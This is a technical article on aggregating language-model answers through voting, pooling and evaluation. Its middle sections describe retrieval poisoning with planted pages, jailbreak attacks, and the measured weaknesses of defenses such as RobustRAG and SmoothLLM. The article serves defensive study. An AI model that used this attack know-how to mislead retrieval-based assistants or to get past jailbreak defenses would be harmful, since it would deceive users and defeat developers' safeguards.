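Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 for crowds in which only a minority knows the truth. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain surprisingly popular answers with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say yes and predict that 95% will say yes. The other 20% know the answer is no but expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.92$. Only 80% actually say yes, so *no* is surprisingly popular, with 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%.

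The rule needs people who know the truth and also expect the others to be wrong. Samples from one language model rarely include such a minority. If a model always gives the same answer and predicts less than full agreement, the rule returns that answer. For example, suppose a model answers yes all 25 times when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 95% of models will answer yes. Yes then has more votes than predicted and wins.

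On HLE, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the signal can point away from the truth. How HLE's makers chose its questions probably explains most of this, since choosing the opposite of the most common answer would also do well there. The paper's appendix describes large gains from the rule on HLE, but its results show none.

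*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tests a version of the surprisingly popular method that estimates how likely each model is to give an answer from the other models' answers, without asking for predictions. It then picks the answer whose count most exceeds the expected count. This did no better than a majority vote. The paper attributes the result to models having less bias to exploit than human crowds, where the majority is often wrong and the surprisingly popular answer is right.

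### Agreement when there is nothing to know

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also checked whether models agree when no answer is right. They generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked the models to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models still agreed with a kappa as high as 0.35. If chance alone produces a match 25% of the time, a kappa of 0.35 means the two models matched on about 51% of the strings. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

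Kappa already corrects for two models both favoring the letter A, so the agreement must depend on the strings. One possible reason is that models tend to pick an answer letter that appears in the string, which they can usually do because most strings of that length contain at least one of the four. The experiment shows that models can agree because of similar habits, without any shared knowledge. It doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions comes from such habits, which may matter little when a model knows something about the subject.

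### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and stronger models. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each answered 305 four-option questions once at temperature zero.

| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
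| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

In Manrique and colleagues' study, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points more accurate than the average model. They conclude that voting doesn't help, because the vote was less accurate than the best model. That is true for a user who knows which model is best, but a user who has to pick blindly does much better with the vote. The vote counted every model equally, including two that were right less than 60% of the time, so a vote among the strongest few might have done better.

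The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of what the models know, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{15} = 0.987$). The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% is therefore much larger than the improvement a better way of combining the answers could achieve.

When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is strong evidence of shared errors, although it is unclear how Manrique and colleagues treated questions that only one model missed, which would count as complete agreement. Some shared errors came from the questions themselves. All 15 models failed on five questions, one of which referred to a document they hadn't received. Two others had "both" or "none" as the right option, and the models tended to choose a more concrete one.

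Choosing which models to put on the panel is one way to reduce shared errors. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more than a more accurate one if it fails on different questions. In their example, four models from different companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, answered a yes/no question about nerve cells correctly by three votes to one. A panel of GPT models averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

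One method for choosing a panel starts with the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer, then keeps adding whichever model provides the most new information until the budget runs out. This worked better than simply picking the most accurate models on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. The method needs questions with known answers to estimate which models tend to get the same questions wrong.

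### Numbers that can cancel

Pooling different models has an advantage when the answer is a number, because one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Suppose a kettle weighs 1,200 grams and three models guess 1,000, 1,150 and 1,500. Their average is 1,217, which is closer than any single guess. Voting on a multiple-choice question can't combine two wrong options into a better answer.

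In general, if $t$ is the true value, $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the estimates and $\bar y$ is their average, then

$$(\bar y - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (y_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (y_i - \bar y)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the estimates minus their variance. Averaging therefore never does worse than the estimates do on average, and for a given average error, it helps more when the estimates differ more. Like an average over biased prompts, an average over models can still do worse than the best model alone.

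Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, found offsetting errors of this kind. They showed three models photos of people, small objects and products for sale, and asked for their weight or price. Llama 3.2 could overestimate a person's weight when the other two models underestimated it, so the median was often closer to the truth. On average, the median of one answer from each model beat 68% of individual guesses. Sampling the same model at several temperatures did not significantly improve accuracy, so the benefit came from using different models.

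The median's record of beating 68% of guesses is less impressive than it sounds, because the middle one of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. Individual models sometimes had a lower error than the median, but no model was best on every task. Like the vote on Colombian law, the median is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust. The test had only 100 items of each kind, and all three models are now old.

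Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, using 960 prompts in total. Pooling reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 points. Some improvement was certain, because they compared the pooled estimates with the average error of individual estimates, and the error of a mean can never exceed that average. They also asked each model for a range around its estimate, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.57). That could help a user decide which estimates to check.

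Pooling different models has also done well in forecasting. According to Talebirad and colleagues, a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others pooled the forecasts of twelve models on 31 yes/no questions and found no significant difference from the pooled forecasts of 925 people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?* describes this as accuracy on par with human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a sizable difference. The comparison with people also doesn't show whether the pool beat its best single model.

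The largest test of numerical pooling found very little benefit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered independently around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

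For a typical model, 91% of the variance in errors came from the error that all its answers to a question share. By the formula for correlated votes, 30 answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models would count as about 1.65, because the models also tend to be wrong in the same direction. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around two million for a typical model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each model's own answers, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single model's combined answers.

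These models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may make fewer errors in common. Still, across this experiment and the photo experiment, pooling worked well when some models guessed too high and others too low, and it did little when all of them were wrong in the same direction.

After three rounds of discussion, in which each model read the others' answers and could revise its own, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but their shared error was essentially unchanged. Models that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among models that answered separately.

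## Inputs chosen to mislead the model

An attacker can cause a shared failure on purpose by planting text where the model will read it. Many systems search the web or a company's files for each question and add the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the shop's assistant uses nine web pages to check whether a kettle works on an induction stove, and a rival has written two of them to say that it doesn't. Asking the question in nine wordings won't help, because every prompt contains the two planted pages.

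### Giving each view a separate part

The alternative is to give each view one page and combine the nine answers. The rival then controls two votes at most, whatever the planted pages contain.

Suppose the leading answer has $a$ votes, the runner-up has $b$, and the attacker controls at most $m$ views. The worst the attacker can do is move $m$ votes from the leader to the runner-up. The leader still wins if $a - m > b + m$, which is the same as

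$$a - b > 2m$$

With nine views and $m = 2$, a result is safe only if the lead is more than four votes. A 7 to 2 result is safe because moving two votes makes it 5 to 4, but moving two votes in a 6 to 3 result reverses it to 4 to 5.

| Votes for the two answers | Lead | Hostile views that cannot change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 to 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
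| 5 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The rule also works backward, which users need because they see the votes only after any attack. If the count is 7 to 2 and two of the seven votes came from planted pages, the count without the attack would have been at worst 5 to 4 for the same answer. With more than two possible answers, the same rule applies to the lead over the runner-up, because one hostile vote can change the gap between any two answers by at most two.

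The guarantee is only that the attacker didn't change the result. If most of the honest pages repeat an outdated specification, the answer is wrong with or without the attacker. The number $m$ is also an assumption about the attacker, and the vote can't confirm it.

Here $m$ counts views, not pages, so if each page appears in two views, one planted page gives the attacker control of two votes. If the nine pages are split into three groups of three, one planted page gives the attacker control of one vote in three, and only a unanimous result is safe. When nine paraphrases all contain the whole input, the attacker may control all nine votes, and the condition would require a lead of more than 18, which is impossible with nine votes.

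### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that uses this design. The model reads each of ten retrieved passages separately, and each time it either answers the question or replies "I don't know". On multiple-choice questions, the system takes a plain vote.

For short free-form answers, it votes on keywords:

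1. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer so that a planted passage can't repeat its way to a high count.
2. Keep the keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers given, or in three answers if that is fewer.
3. Ask the model to answer the question from the surviving keywords alone, without the passages.

When all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of the answers to be kept, so a single planted passage can't add a keyword by itself. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages as the model writes, so a planted passage can change any token's total by at most 1.

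Xiang and colleagues computed how many questions the system would get right no matter what an attacker who knew its whole design wrote in one of the ten passages. With Llama 2 7B on 100 multiple-choice news questions, this guaranteed accuracy was 69%. Without an attack, the system's accuracy was 78%, compared with 79% for the undefended system. Guaranteed accuracy was much lower when the model had to write its own short answers. On that task, the keyword version's accuracy was 64% without an attack, and its guaranteed accuracy was 34%.

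In tests with two known attacks, the keyword version still scored 64% on the short answers, while the undefended system fell to 1% under one attack and 9% under the other. The 34% is a guaranteed minimum against any attack, whereas the 64% applies only to those two. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are hostile, because the honest ones no longer outnumber them.

### How RobustRAG has held up

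*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original, tested the keyword version with GPT-4o mini. The attack planted instructions in either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked of ten passages from the search. The first three columns show the percentage of factual questions answered correctly, and the last shows a model's score out of 100 for written biographies.

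| System | Questions, no attack | Top passage hostile | Last passage hostile | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 |

RobustRAG held up under attack, but it lowered scores by six points on ordinary questions and by about twenty on biographies, where a list of keywords loses most of what a passage contains. Shen and colleagues keep the separate answers but use them only to choose passages. A second model marks which answers contradict each other, and the system finds the largest set of passages without contradictions between their answers, choosing higher-ranked passages if sets tie. The main model then reads that set together.

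This recovers the lost accuracy, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds with high probability when there are many passages, at most a fifth of them are hostile, and the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. With 50 passages, a version that samples small groups of them did fairly well until 40% were hostile, while RobustRAG's performance dropped sharply at a much lower percentage. The attack in that test replaced the lowest-ranked passages, which favors a method that relies on rank.

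Separate views of the input work badly for questions that need several parts of it at once. To decide whether a customer can still return a kettle, for example, the assistant needs both the delivery date from the order record and the time limit from the returns policy, so a view containing only one of them isn't enough. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest breaking harder ones into smaller questions.

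Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested an adapted version of the keyword vote with a small Llama model and five retrieved passages, on 100 questions that usually need one passage and 100 that need two documents. On the one-passage questions, a single planted passage got its false answer into 64 replies without the defense and 42 with it. On the two-document questions, the count was 60 either way, because the defense removed the false answer from 15 replies and introduced it into 15 others. A plausible reason is that genuine passages often can't answer a two-document question alone, while a planted passage states its answer outright.

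These counts include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When another model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, the defense still reduced the count on the one-passage questions from 42 to 20.

The keyword threshold may have added to the failures. If the adaptation kept the original setting of one fifth, a keyword had to appear in only one of five answers, so a keyword from a single planted passage would survive. The same can happen in the original system whenever only five of the ten passages yield an answer. Dahal and Xiong stress that they adapted the method and didn't reproduce it exactly, so their results are better evidence about the design than about the original program.

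They also ran the defense on 200 one-passage questions without any attack. Of the 92 that the undefended system got right, the defended one got 56 right and 17 wrong. The judging model gave no clear verdict on the other 19.

Reading passages separately takes more calls, but response time rises by less than the number of calls because each call reads only one passage and the calls can run in parallel. With ten passages, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) still describes the overhead as high for systems that have to answer in real time, since the number of calls grows with the number of documents.

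### Planted agreement

An attacker who can plant one page can often plant several. When Dahal and Xiong planted enough passages to make up most of the five retrieved, the defended system endorsed the false answer on 57% of the one-passage questions and 71% of the two-document ones, counting only questions the judging model could decide. The margin rule gives no protection here because the attacker has the majority.

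One partial remedy is to count owners instead of pages. If all the pages from one website go to the same view, ten pages on that site control one vote. This fails if the attacker uses several sites that look unrelated.

*GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved documents by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated, but honest documents that closely agree can look coordinated too. Planted documents can also be accurate. *Factual Yet One-Sided* describes collections of true documents that all support one side, so a vote among them returns that side.

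When sources conflict, *Socrates-RAG* (2026) searches for independent evidence about the premises behind their claims and gives no answer if it finds none. It did better than a comparison method on 8 of 48 test cases and worse on 1, a promising result from a small sample. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers 13 attacks and 7 defenses and concludes that current defenses don't reliably protect against poisoning.

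### Randomized smoothing

Separate views are easy to build when the input already comes in parts. For a single text, a builder can create partial views at random. This idea, *randomized smoothing*, comes from image recognition, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that a vote over many noisy copies of an image can't change if an attacker alters the image only slightly. Their proof uses noise made of small numerical changes, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a word can't be changed slightly in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

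Methods for text therefore hide or replace words. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the smoothed answer to a text $w$ as the most likely one over random alterations $T(w)$:

$$g(w) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(T(w)) = c]$$

where $f$ is the original classifier.

In the simplest case, the program hides words at random, and the margin rule gives the guarantee. Suppose each word stays visible with probability $\rho$, and the attacker changes $d$ words without adding or removing any. A view that hides all $d$ of them is the same as it would have been without the attack. The share of views that the attacker can affect is therefore

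$$\Delta = 1 - (1-\rho)^d$$

and the result can't change if the leading answer is ahead by more than $2\Delta$ of the votes.

If each view shows a tenth of the words and the attacker changes two, 19% of the views contain a changed word, and a lead of more than 38 percentage points is safe. With seven changed words, no lead is large enough. If each view shows half of the words, no lead is large enough even when only one word is changed. The views therefore have to hide most of the text, but a model that sees one word in ten of the kettle message probably can't tell what the customer wants. The program also has to estimate the shares from a limited number of views, so the lead has to be slightly larger in practice.

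### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each, often 10%. It then runs the model on every copy, checks whether each reply is a refusal, and returns a reply that matches the majority.

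Every copy contains nearly all of the hostile text, so the margin rule doesn't apply. The method instead depends on one family of attacks, which add unreadable text to a request, often failing when a few characters change. The defense succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies. If the attack fails on each copy independently with probability $\alpha$, the chance of success with ten copies is 95% when $\alpha = 0.7$ but only 15% when $\alpha = 0.3$.

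Robey and colleagues derived a formal guarantee by assuming that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. In their tests, the success rate of unreadable attacks on Llama 2 fell from about 51% to below 1%. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change and doesn't drop to zero. In one of their fitted curves for Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. Their revised guarantee allows for this, but it uses failure rates measured on known attacks, so it doesn't extend to new kinds of attack.

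Fluent attacks, which read like ordinary requests, are harder to stop because changing a few characters rarely changes what a sentence means. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of unreadable attacks on the older model Vicuna from 95.2% to 8.6%, but that of a fluent attack only from 98% to 52%. The fluent attack's success rate rose to 60% when the attacker could adjust to the defense. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defenses, tested nine kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and reports success rates against SmoothLLM between 0% and 60%, averaging 20%.

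In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 fluent attacks on six newer open models. On average, 13.3% succeeded without a defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, and 16.0% with a vote over replies to seven meaning-preserving rewrites of the prompt. The small increases don't show that voting does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Rewriting preserves a fluent attack's meaning in every copy. The choice of model mattered far more, since four of the six refused every attack even without a defense.

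The noise also worsens replies to ordinary requests, because the returned reply answers an altered prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy at following instructions from 61.6% to 31.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 63.2% to 44.0%. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports a drop from 69.7% to 58.0% on general benchmarks, with about 4% of requests refused. Ten copies also take ten calls. Robey and colleagues found that two copies already stopped most unreadable attacks, so a builder who faces only those could make far fewer calls.

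Rewriting the copies in clean language damages ordinary requests less than adding random characters does, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) used paraphrases, summaries and similar changes instead. Lin and colleagues add noise and then have a model repair the text. They use the repaired copies only to decide whether to answer. If the model accepts most of them, it answers the original prompt. With their best version, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 58.0%, close to the 61.6% it reached without a defense. The strongest fluent attack still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 60%.

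## Testing a consensus before relying on it

The margin rule limits what planted text can change, but it doesn't show how often a consensus is right. That depends on the model, the questions and the views, so published results can't give the answer for a particular system. A team can measure this with a modest test on its own questions. Part of the test needs only calls to the model, and the rest needs a few hundred questions with known answers.

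### Without known answers

To test a consensus, you can start with about 200 inputs of the kind the system will receive and use the settings it will run with. On each input, you run the original prompt five times, then run five views (different ways of asking the question) once each. Each set of five answers makes ten pairs. The share of pairs that differ, averaged over all the inputs, is the rerun rate for the repeated prompt and the view rate for the five views.

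The view rate includes sampling noise too, because each view's answer is also a random draw. If prompt $i$ gives answer $a$ with probability $p_i(a)$, two runs of it differ with probability $D_i = 1 - \sum_a p_i(a)^2$, and one run each of prompts $i$ and $j$ differ with probability $D_{ij} = 1 - \sum_a p_i(a)\,p_j(a)$. Subtracting gives

$$D_{ij} - \frac{D_i + D_j}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(p_i(a) - p_j(a)\bigr)^2$$

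The effect of wording is how often runs of two different forms disagree, minus the average of how often two runs of the same form disagree. It is zero when the wording makes no difference. In the kettle example at temperature 1, two runs of the plain form differ 44.5% of the time, two runs of the reworded form differ 54.5% of the time, and one run of each differ 55.8% of the time, so the effect of wording is 6.3 points. A team that reran only the plain form would see a gap of 11 points, because answers to the reworded form also vary more between runs. If the gap is too small to interpret, the team can remove this error by running every form twice.

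If answers change about as often when the same wording is repeated as when the question is reworded, sampling causes the instability. If they change much more often when the question is reworded, the wording matters, and someone should read the inputs on which the versions disagree, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or a bad paraphrase. If answers rarely change in either case, a vote will have little effect, whether the answers are right or wrong.

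The rate at which a model changes its answers when a question is altered means little without a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of bias.

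Reruns also have to keep everything else fixed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models pick the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the question's most common verdict, and switching to an equivalent prompt template changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. At temperature zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to computing noise, but the order of the two answers was random from run to run, apparently in this test too. A judge that favors the first answer would change its verdict for that reason alone, which could explain why the verdicts on one question still split evenly at temperature zero.

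The opposite mistake is to use reruns that can't vary. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) had six open models judge online discussions under five versions of the instructions, then five times under the original version. The five reruns were identical, at least partly because the software used fixed random seeds. Reruns also match when the system returns a stored reply. In such cases the rerun rate has to be zero, so it doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary by chance.

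The rate at which results change between runs also differs between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed between two runs. The number per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A team that changes models should measure the rate again.

### With known answers

The rest of the test has four steps.

1. Collect at least 200 typical questions and have people settle the right answers without seeing the model's. Set some questions aside for a final check.
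2. Run each view once, and run the best single prompt as many times as there are views. Store every answer.
3. Compute the accuracy of each view, of the consensus and of the same-budget baseline. Then compute the *oracle*, which counts a question as solved if any view got it right, and the error rate among unanimous answers.
4. Run everything a second time and count how many final answers change.

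Here are invented results for 200 customer messages that the shop sorts into five categories, using five views.

| Invented result | Messages out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one call: right | 164 | 82% |
| The other four views, one call each: right | 161, 160, 158, 157 | 79% to 81% |
| Consensus of the five views: right | 164 | 82% |
| Original prompt five times, most common answer: right | 166 | 83% |
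| At least one of the five views right (oracle) | 184 | 92% |
| Single call: answer changed on the second run | 26 | 13% |
| Consensus: answer changed on the second run | 14 | 7% |
| Original prompt five times: answer changed on the second run | 15 | 7.5% |

The consensus changes about half as often as a single call and is exactly as accurate. Repeating the original prompt does just as well on both counts, so the four extra wordings add no benefit over repetition. The test without known answers would have suggested this, because two different views disagree on 14% of these messages on average, while two runs of the original prompt disagree on 13%.

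The shop can repeat the original prompt and stop maintaining paraphrases if it only wants the same message to get the same label more often. To get more accurate labels, it has to look at where the errors are.

| Votes of the five views | Messages | Consensus wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Split | 50 | 24 | 48% |

Two thirds of the errors are in the 50 split messages, which are a quarter of the total. If a person labels those 50 correctly, 188 of the 200 messages come out right (94%), far better than any vote in the first table. The shop should therefore use split votes to find doubtful messages, and not expect the vote to resolve them. Whether that is worth doing depends on what a person's time costs compared with a wrong label.

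### Telling a real difference from luck

All the methods answered the same questions, so any two should be compared with McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the questions exactly one of the two got right, as in the earlier check of a paraphrase. Suppose only the repeated prompt was right on 7 messages and only the consensus was right on 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 77% of the time, so the lead of 166 to 164 is not good evidence that the repeated prompt is better.

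The number of questions needed follows from the same counts. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one method gets right and $\delta$ is the true difference in accuracy, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the difference 80% of the time when it has about

$$N = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

questions. This is a rewritten form of the formula that Kotawala (2026) uses in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In Kotawala's example, telling 65% from 60% takes 1,028 questions when the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.3, which makes $d$ about 33%. Several common calculators assume separate groups of questions, and adjusting their output for the correlation in the obvious way gives 515, half of what the test needs.

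In the invented test, suppose the single call and the consensus were each right on 9 messages that the other got wrong. Then $d$ is 9%, and a test of 200 messages could reliably detect only a difference of about six points or more. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 1,760 messages. A result of "no more accurate" therefore means that any gain is probably small, but it doesn't rule one out. When labels are expensive and calls are cheap, a team can also score each question by the average of several runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, rerunning models usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging helps considerably.

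Testing on the questions set aside in the first step guards against a lucky first result. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) compared 16 samples of a fixed prompt with 16 samples that each shuffled the input differently. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model's vote by 6.3 points on the first set, by 2.6 on 384 fresh questions and by 0.3 on another 768. They had filtered the first set, which may explain some of the drop, but a team that tested only on that set would have adopted a method with almost no benefit on ordinary questions.

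Their other task shows why measuring the accuracy of each view can't replace measuring the accuracy of the vote. The model had to sort 16 words, and shuffling them raised the vote's accuracy from 57.4% to 78.5%. Single answers were no more accurate than before, but the wrong ones were no longer the same.

### Reviewing the unanimous answers

Suppose a team reviews 300 unanimous answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is $e$, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is $(1-e)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about 0.01. In general, after $n$ cases without an error, the 95% upper limit is roughly

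$$\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. Fifty clean cases allow an error rate of 6%, and a team that needs to rule out one error in a thousand has to check 3,000. A single error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Drug researchers apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of zero events is only as reliable as the search for them. The same applies to a report of zero errors among unanimous answers. A reviewer who sees five matching answers before reading the message will tend to agree with them, so reviewers should label the message first. They should also draw the sample at random from all the unanimous cases instead of picking the ones that look odd.

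Checking only the split cases leaves the unanimous errors uncorrected and uncounted. When five samples disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked the model again with an instruction to reason step by step, and otherwise they kept the answer. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. The remaining 7.7% is 40 of the 520 cases, exactly the number of unanimous wrong answers. Asking again in every case scored 100%, which is suspiciously high for the weaker models, so the size of the gain is doubtful. Whatever its size, asking again only after a disagreement cannot correct unanimous errors.

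The shop can estimate how many wrong labels it would miss by trusting unanimous votes. If 7,500 of its 10,000 monthly messages get unanimous votes and 8% of those are wrong, 600 wrong labels would go unquestioned each month. Reviewing 300 of the 7,500 would turn up about 24 errors, enough to show that there is a problem and probably what kind. A better model would still need this review, because Tan and colleagues found that larger models made about as many errors that recurred in every sample as smaller ones did.

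### How far the oracle is ahead of the vote

The *oracle gap*, the oracle's accuracy minus the vote's, is the most that any method of choosing among the existing answers could gain over the vote. It is 20 messages, or ten percentage points, in the invented table, and was about six problems out of 50 on the olympiad problems described earlier.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, recommends measuring this gap before building a verifier, then measuring how much of it the verifier recovers and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones. Across 2,888 trials, Hu compared several ways of choosing one of the five programs a Qwen model wrote for each programming problem.

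| How the system chose the program | Solved | Wrong first programs replaced by right ones | Right first programs replaced by wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first program | 72.3% | – | – |
| A different model chose | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| A model of the same family chose | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Tests given in the problem | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
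| Oracle | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

Choosing programs with the tests given in the problem closed more than two thirds of the gap. This result is probably optimistic for other uses, because those tests are close to the ones that decide the final score, and most real tasks don't come with tests. The two models that chose by reading the programs found many correct ones, but they lost much of the gain by switching away from programs that already worked.

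If $R$ is the share of questions where the current answer is wrong but another candidate is right, and $C$ the share where the current answer is right, the net gain from a verifier is

$$Rq - Ch$$

where $q$ is the fraction of $R$ that it fixes and $h$ the fraction of $C$ that it spoils. In the shop's test, a verifier that fixes half of the 20 recoverable messages has to spoil fewer than 10 of the 164 that are already right, a harm rate of about 6%. A verifier with a worse record lowers accuracy, however many errors it catches.

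If at least one of several answers is right only slightly more often than the first answer, that is a reason not to use a consensus. On graduate-level science questions, Hu's model got 47.6% right with its first answer, and at least one of its five answers was right on 50.7%. All five answers were identical 87.5% of the time. Voting scored 46.0%, lower than the first answer. Having a model choose among the five corrected 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones.

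The oracle has to use the same number of calls as the finished system, because its score can only rise with more calls. Li and Li reanalyzed stored answers from Llama 3 70B to competition mathematics problems. Between 16 and 1,024 samples per problem, the oracle score, which is the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that only a verifier can use the extra successes.

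Luck also raises the oracle, especially when there are few options, as the Colombian law questions showed. Only one view was right in 14 of the shop's 20 recoverable messages, and with five categories, some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A useful check is to compute the oracle for five runs of the original prompt. If it is also near 184, the gap comes from sampling and not from the views.

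### What to do with the results

| Pattern in the test | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| The consensus beats the same-budget baseline, and does so again on the questions set aside | Keep the consensus |
| One prompt, alone or repeated, does as well as the consensus | Use that prompt, and repeat it only if steadier answers are worth the calls |
| Most errors are in split cases | Send split cases to a person |
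| The oracle is far ahead of the vote, and something can check an answer | Add a verifier |
| The oracle is close to the vote, and many errors are unanimous | Clarify the question, supply the missing information or change the model |

Several of these can be true at once, and the shop's results fit the second, third and possibly fourth rows. The larger GPT-4.1 model did not do better on split cases, so the team should check that a stronger model does before using it for them instead of a person.

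Some improvements take fewer resources than a verifier. On hard competition mathematics, Hu grouped answers by algebraic equality instead of comparing their text, which raised accuracy by 4.7 points with the same five samples.

### Paying for fewer calls

Extra calls improve accuracy very little when the model is strong and the questions are easy. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested self-consistency on two Gemini 2.5 models. Twenty samples raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.4 points on questions that combine facts from several documents. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Fifteen answers used about fifteen times as many tokens as one.

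If the test covered all 500 problems, taking three samples per problem fixed six errors with 1,000 extra calls, and taking twelve more fixed another two with a further 6,000 calls. But fifteen samples removed eight of the ten errors, which could justify the extra calls if each error is serious. Loo's argument is therefore about whether the gain is worth the extra calls, and it is sound for tests on which models already make few errors. The benefit may still be large on harder questions, which Loo didn't test.

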